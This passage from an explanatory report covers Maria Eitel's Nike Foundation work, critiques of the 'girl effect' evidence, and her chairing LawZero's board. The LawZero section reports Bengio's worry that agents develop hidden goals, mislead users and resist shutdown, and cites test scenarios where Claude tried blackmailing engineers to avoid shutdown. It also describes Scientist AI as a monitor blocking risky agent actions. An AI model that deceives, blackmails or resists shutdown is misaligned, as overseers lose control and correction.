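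In its press release, the Nike Foundation mostly used the high estimates. It quoted the 68% without the adjusted 54%, and said that teenage pregnancy cost India $383 billion over a lifetime. It also said that closing the gap in joblessness between girls and boys could raise GDP by up to 4.4%, or 4.9% after leaving out young people in school. In the paper's abstract, the gain is at most 1.2% after adjusting for students, women's lower pay and the effect on wages. The release did give the full range for teenage pregnancy, from 1% to 30% of GDP.

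Chaaban and Cunningham regarded their totals, which left out benefits to health and to the next generation, as underestimates. That is fair as a point about the size of the problem, but they did not subtract the cost of schools, teachers or training, or compare investing in girls with other uses of the money. The foundation's headline, which called investment in girls "the highest return", therefore went beyond what the paper had calculated.

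### The Liberian trial

Better evidence came from Liberia, where the government tested job training for young women as part of the World Bank's Adolescent Girls Initiative, which the Nike Foundation and five governments supported. Participants spent six months in class, with free childcare, then got six months of help finding work or starting a business.

A computer lottery assigned 1,273 applicants to the first round of training and 808 to wait for the second. Because the assignment was random, a later difference between the groups was probably due to the training. *The Impact of an Adolescent Girls Employment Program* (Adoho, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2014) compared 1,601 of the women about seven months after classes ended.

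Before the programme, 38% of the women had some way of earning money. The training raised that share by 18 percentage points relative to women still waiting for it. Average weekly earnings rose by 80%, from about $10 to $18. The business course cost about as much as three years of the extra income, so it would pay for itself if the gains lasted that long.

Women who studied business more than doubled their earnings. Those who trained for paid jobs, such as driving, cleaning or office work, were more likely to be working afterwards, but their earnings did not rise significantly. Paid jobs were scarce in urban Liberia, and even among the women trained for them, those who found work were as likely to be self-employed as to have an employer.

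The trial is good evidence that a well-run programme can help young women, but weaker evidence for the girl effect argument. Participants were 23 on average, and about two-thirds were already mothers, so most were past the point when Eitel had thought it was too late. Still, teenagers gained more than women in their twenties, which somewhat supports starting early.

The programme also did not reach the most disadvantaged. Applicants had to be able to read and do basic arithmetic, and the training had no statistically significant effect on employment among the poorest fifth of participants. Adoho and colleagues found better food security in participants' households, but no overall effect on fertility and little sign of benefits to other people. The follow-up was too short to show whether the women's children would do better. The women in the comparison group also knew they would be trained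 later, so they may have put less effort into finding work in the meantime.

### The critics and the replies to them

Moeller spent about ten years studying the Nike Foundation's work, including a year with charities it funded in Rio de Janeiro. She objects to treating girls as an investment at all. She argues that when girls are educated for the return, programmes that treat education as a right lose out, as do girls who promise a smaller return. She also thinks the approach makes girls responsible for ending poverty that governments and companies helped cause through unequal distribution and poor working conditions. Nike's history with its contract factories makes that criticism stronger.

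In one Rio programme, girls and young women took courses in office work and entrepreneurship. At the start some wanted to be doctors or vets, but six months later nearly all of them hoped to be administrative assistants. Those who found work mostly got low-paid jobs, in call centres or taking tickets at a bus station, which Moeller thought they could probably have found without the course. She had no comparison group like the one in Liberia, so that judgement is hard to check. She did see benefits, above all that the programmes gave girls a safe place to learn and make friends.

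Hickel, an anthropologist, makes a broader case against the idea in *The 'girl effect'* (2014). He argues that it blames poverty on local families and customs and draws attention away from debt, tax evasion, labour exploitation and the economic conditions that lenders impose on poor countries. In his view, this leaves women and girls to pull themselves out of poverty that outsiders caused, sometimes the same outsiders who offer to help them. Training in Liberia did raise incomes while those larger problems remained, which partly answers his argument. But he could fairly point to the shortage of paid jobs in both Liberia and Rio, which training would not fix.

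The main defence of the foundation's language is that it persuaded people with money. Eitel recalled that when she began, "nobody thought it was an issue", and that people started to listen as she kept making the economic case. Chaaban and Cunningham hoped that "stark figures" would make policymakers reconsider how little they spent on girls. ICAI's findings partly support this defence. The people it interviewed credited Girl Hub and the Nike Foundation with getting donors and officials to think more about girls, though other organisations were pressing for the same thing. ICAI also noted that Girl Hub's plans, unlike the slogan, took account of families, communities and the behaviour of men and boys.

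The aid charity CARE, which Moeller had criticised for using similar language, conceded much of her argument. In its reply, CARE described its work on social norms and domestic workers' rights, but admitted that charities fall back on simple stories about investment because some of their audience is uncomfortable with deeper political change. This explains why the message spread, but it doesn't make the 90% figure or the larger GDP estimates more reliable.

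### Independence in 2015

In September 2015 the Nike Foundation turned Girl Effect into an independent nonprofit. Finkelmeyer calls the break abrupt, and Derry sees it as proof that the girls had become expendable once Nike had new priorities. Derry's view may be too harsh, since Nike kept supporting the new organisation.

Farah Ramzan Golant became Girl Effect's chief executive. Eitel stepped down as president and chief executive of the Nike Foundation and became its co-chair, while chairing Girl Effect. She held both positions until May 2021, according to her biography on InsiderTrades, and by January 2026 she was chair emeritus of Girl Effect.

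## How did she come to chair LawZero's board, and what does the role involve?

After 2015 Eitel moved from running organisations to overseeing them. She chaired Girl Effect and took several part-time posts on boards and councils. In 2017 she moderated the first meetings of Time's Up, a campaign against workplace sexual harassment that women in the American film industry started after the accusations against the producer Harvey Weinstein.

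A profile of Eitel on the recruitment site Stackforce, apparently copied from her LinkedIn page, has the longest list of these posts. She was a director of the crowdfunding company GoFundMe from 2017 to 2021 and a visiting fellow at Oxford's school of government in 2017 and 2018. She sits on the board of the Seattle Kraken, an ice hockey team, and joined advisory bodies at the MIT Media Lab in 2010 and the World Surf League in 2019. The profile lists the Media Lab and World Surf League posts as past in one place and current in another.

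Her most substantial board post was at Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack. She joined in 2018, or in March 2019 according to the Stackforce profile, and left in March 2025. Either way, she joined before the company went public in September 2019. She first chaired the compensation committee, which sets senior executives' pay, and later led the search for new directors. These governance roles did not require her to judge Cloudflare's engineering.

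### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, after developing it at Mila, the Montréal AI institute he founded. He was worried about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing software or booking flights. Companies train agents to achieve results, and Bengio argues that this training can produce hidden goals, which a system may then pursue by misleading its users or resisting shutdown. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, gives an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude model sometimes tried to blackmail engineers in test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

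LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, would predict without acting. When asked a question, it would estimate how likely each possible answer is and report this honestly. It would have no goals of its own, which Bengio believes would give it far less reason to deceive anyone. Researchers could use it to find and test hypotheses. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and a safeguard would block the action if the risk was too high.

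Bengio told Goldman that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few researchers who worry about catastrophic risks share his optimism. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), announced in July, puts the argument in mathematical form. It presents a formal safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Such a case can show that a design is sound if its assumptions hold, but not that the finished system will be as useful as the agents companies already sell.

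Bengio thinks LawZero will need more than a technical solution, even if the design works. Whoever controls a system without goals can still use it for their own, and he told Goldman that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". LawZero will have to decide whom to work with, how to share its results and how to keep them from becoming "a tool of domination". He wants the board to help make those decisions in line with democratic values and human rights.

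These decisions will be hard. LawZero wants its AI to be a global public good, which is a reason to share it widely, but sharing it more widely gives LawZero less control over how people use it.

### The appointment

LawZero announced its board on 15 January 2026, with Eitel as chair and five other directors.

| Director | Position or background |
|---|---|
| Maria Eitel (chair) | Founder of the Nike Foundation and Girl Effect |
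| Yoshua Bengio | Co-president and scientific director of LawZero |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former justice of the California Supreme Court |
| Yuval Noah Harari | Historian and author of *Sapiens* |
| Valérie Pisano | President and chief executive of Mila |
| John Rose | Senior adviser to the bank Rothschild & Co; chief executive of Rolls-Royce from 1996 to 2011 |

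Three firms supported the recruitment and the work on LawZero's governance: the executive and board search firm Egon Zehnder, the nonprofit adviser Bridgespan Group, and the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais. Bengio said LawZero had chosen all its appointees for their professional records but "first and foremost for their deep commitment to humanity". The announcement does not explain why LawZero wanted Eitel in particular or who first suggested her.

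The evidence favours January 2026 as the date of Eitel's appointment, though some accounts give 2025. LawZero announced it on 15 January, the Stackforce profile gives the same month, and in March LawZero still described the board as "recently established". Eitel may well have accepted before the end of 2025, since a search involving three firms takes time. Without a record of when she did, the announcement date is the safest to use.

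### What the chair does

Eitel chairs the board but does not manage LawZero, which Bengio and Sam Ramadori run as co-presidents. Ramadori was formerly chief executive of BrainBox AI, which uses AI to make buildings more energy-efficient. LawZero describes the arrangement as combining Bengio's scientific leadership with Ramadori's experience of running and expanding organisations. Ramadori is not a director, so Bengio is the only executive on the board.

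A nonprofit's board normally approves its budget and main plans, appoints its top executives and can dismiss them. The chair sets the agenda with the executives, runs the meetings and speaks for the directors between meetings. Suppose a defence ministry asked to use Scientist AI. Bengio and Ramadori would probably handle the talks, but a decision that important would normally go to the board, and Eitel would have to make sure the directors had enough information and time to decide. She would usually have one vote, like the other directors. LawZero's announcements do not describe her exact powers.

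Eitel also has help from the board's secretary, Justine Gauthier, who is LawZero's general counsel and worked on the project from its beginnings at Mila, according to LawZero's *Justine Gauthier*. A secretary typically prepares the board's papers and keeps the minutes. Company lawyers often do this job, though it means that the directors get much of their legal advice from someone who works for the executives they oversee.

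Bengio is the only AI researcher on the board, so the other directors must rely heavily on him to judge the science, even though he is one of the two people whose work they supervise. Pisano knows the field from running Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded and still advises, but her background is in strategy and staffing, including a period as chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil. Eitel, Cuéllar, Harari and Rose are the only directors with no position at Mila and no other role at LawZero. Part of Eitel's job is to make sure they can question Bengio's plans, with advice from other scientists if necessary.

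LawZero also has a Global Advisory Council. Its first member was Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. Jacinda Ardern, prime minister of New Zealand from 2017 to 2023, joined on 5 March 2026 (LawZero, *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*, 2026). She had co-founded the Christchurch Call, through which governments and technology companies work to remove terrorist content from the internet. That experience is directly relevant to LawZero, which also has to get states and companies to agree on how to handle a technology.

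Council members are unpaid volunteers. LawZero describes the duties of the council and the board together, as strategic oversight and keeping the organisation to its mission, which makes the two roles hard to tell apart. An advisory council can warn or recommend, and its members may help the organisation gain access to governments, but directors normally make the binding decisions.

It is uncertain whether all six directors are still on the board. LawZero named the same six in March, but by June its *Team* page showed only a chair, three other directors, and Bengio under his executive title, which is one person fewer. Someone may have left, or the page may have been incomplete. Eitel still had a biography on the site in June.

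### Money from Canada and Germany

In January LawZero gave the board and council three priorities for the year: to guide its fundraising and its strategy for obtaining computing power, and to help it expand internationally. These are closely connected, because training and testing a large AI model takes many expensive chips, and a nonprofit with no product to sell needs donors or governments to pay for them.

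LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors. In August 2025, a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety tests and algorithms helped bring the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant. Its other backers include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute, both of which fund work on extreme risks.

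Government money came next. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). That month LawZero still could not say how much it wanted from Ottawa or hoped to raise in total (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*).

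On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. The full amount would be roughly six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025, at about 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar. The technology news site BetaKit wrote in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) that LawZero had "secured" the money, but LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" that amount, so the final sum could be smaller.

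LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. The commitment therefore advances all three of the priorities from January. Eitel shared responsibility for fundraising as chair, but her title alone is not enough to credit her with the commitment. The two governments were already discussing LawZero about a month after it announced her appointment, and their interest probably began earlier. It is not clear whether she took part in the later negotiations.

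The money does make it harder for her to keep LawZero independent. LawZero has said it is a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", but if the full amount arrives, two governments will have provided most of its funding. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms", which is a narrower aim than a global public good. Governments can pay for research without directing it, as they do at universities. But LawZero could find it difficult to refuse a request from Ottawa or Berlin while it depended on them for its computers and salaries, and the board would have to be willing to refuse.

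### What she has said about AI

LawZero's January and March announcements reveal little about Eitel's views on AI. They quote Bengio, Ramadori and Ardern but not her. Goldman's article names her as chair and then reports Bengio's opinions. Her biography on LawZero's website covers her career without mentioning her views on the technology. Her decision to chair the board suggests that she supports LawZero's mission, but not that she agrees with Bengio about how likely a catastrophe is or whether Scientist AI will work.

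The Stackforce profile says that her work now focuses on AI safety and on AI's "capacity to make our lives better". It also calls her the founder of Plan-A, an initiative that brings together leaders from different fields so that humanity "not only survives but thrives in the age of AI". If those are her words, she thinks AI could threaten human survival, but she also expects large benefits if people handle it well.

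Plan-A worked with RAND, an American research organisation, to adapt RAND's Cold War strategic exercises to AI, according to a profile of Eitel. Participants in such exercises typically play governments in an imagined crisis and decide what to do with incomplete information. The original exercises, according to the profile, helped develop ideas about nuclear deterrence and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison suggests an interest in how leaders would behave in an AI crisis, which is a different problem from the one LawZero's researchers are trying to solve.

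This comes from a copy of a profile that she or someone working for her presumably wrote, so it is weak evidence for her views and weaker still for what RAND did. The profile gives no date for Plan-A, so it is unclear whether the initiative led her to LawZero or came afterwards. Stackforce also calls her "a leader in AI safety", which it labels as an inference by its own AI, so the description adds no evidence. The profile does not include her opinion of Scientist AI or of how governments should regulate the companies building more powerful agents.
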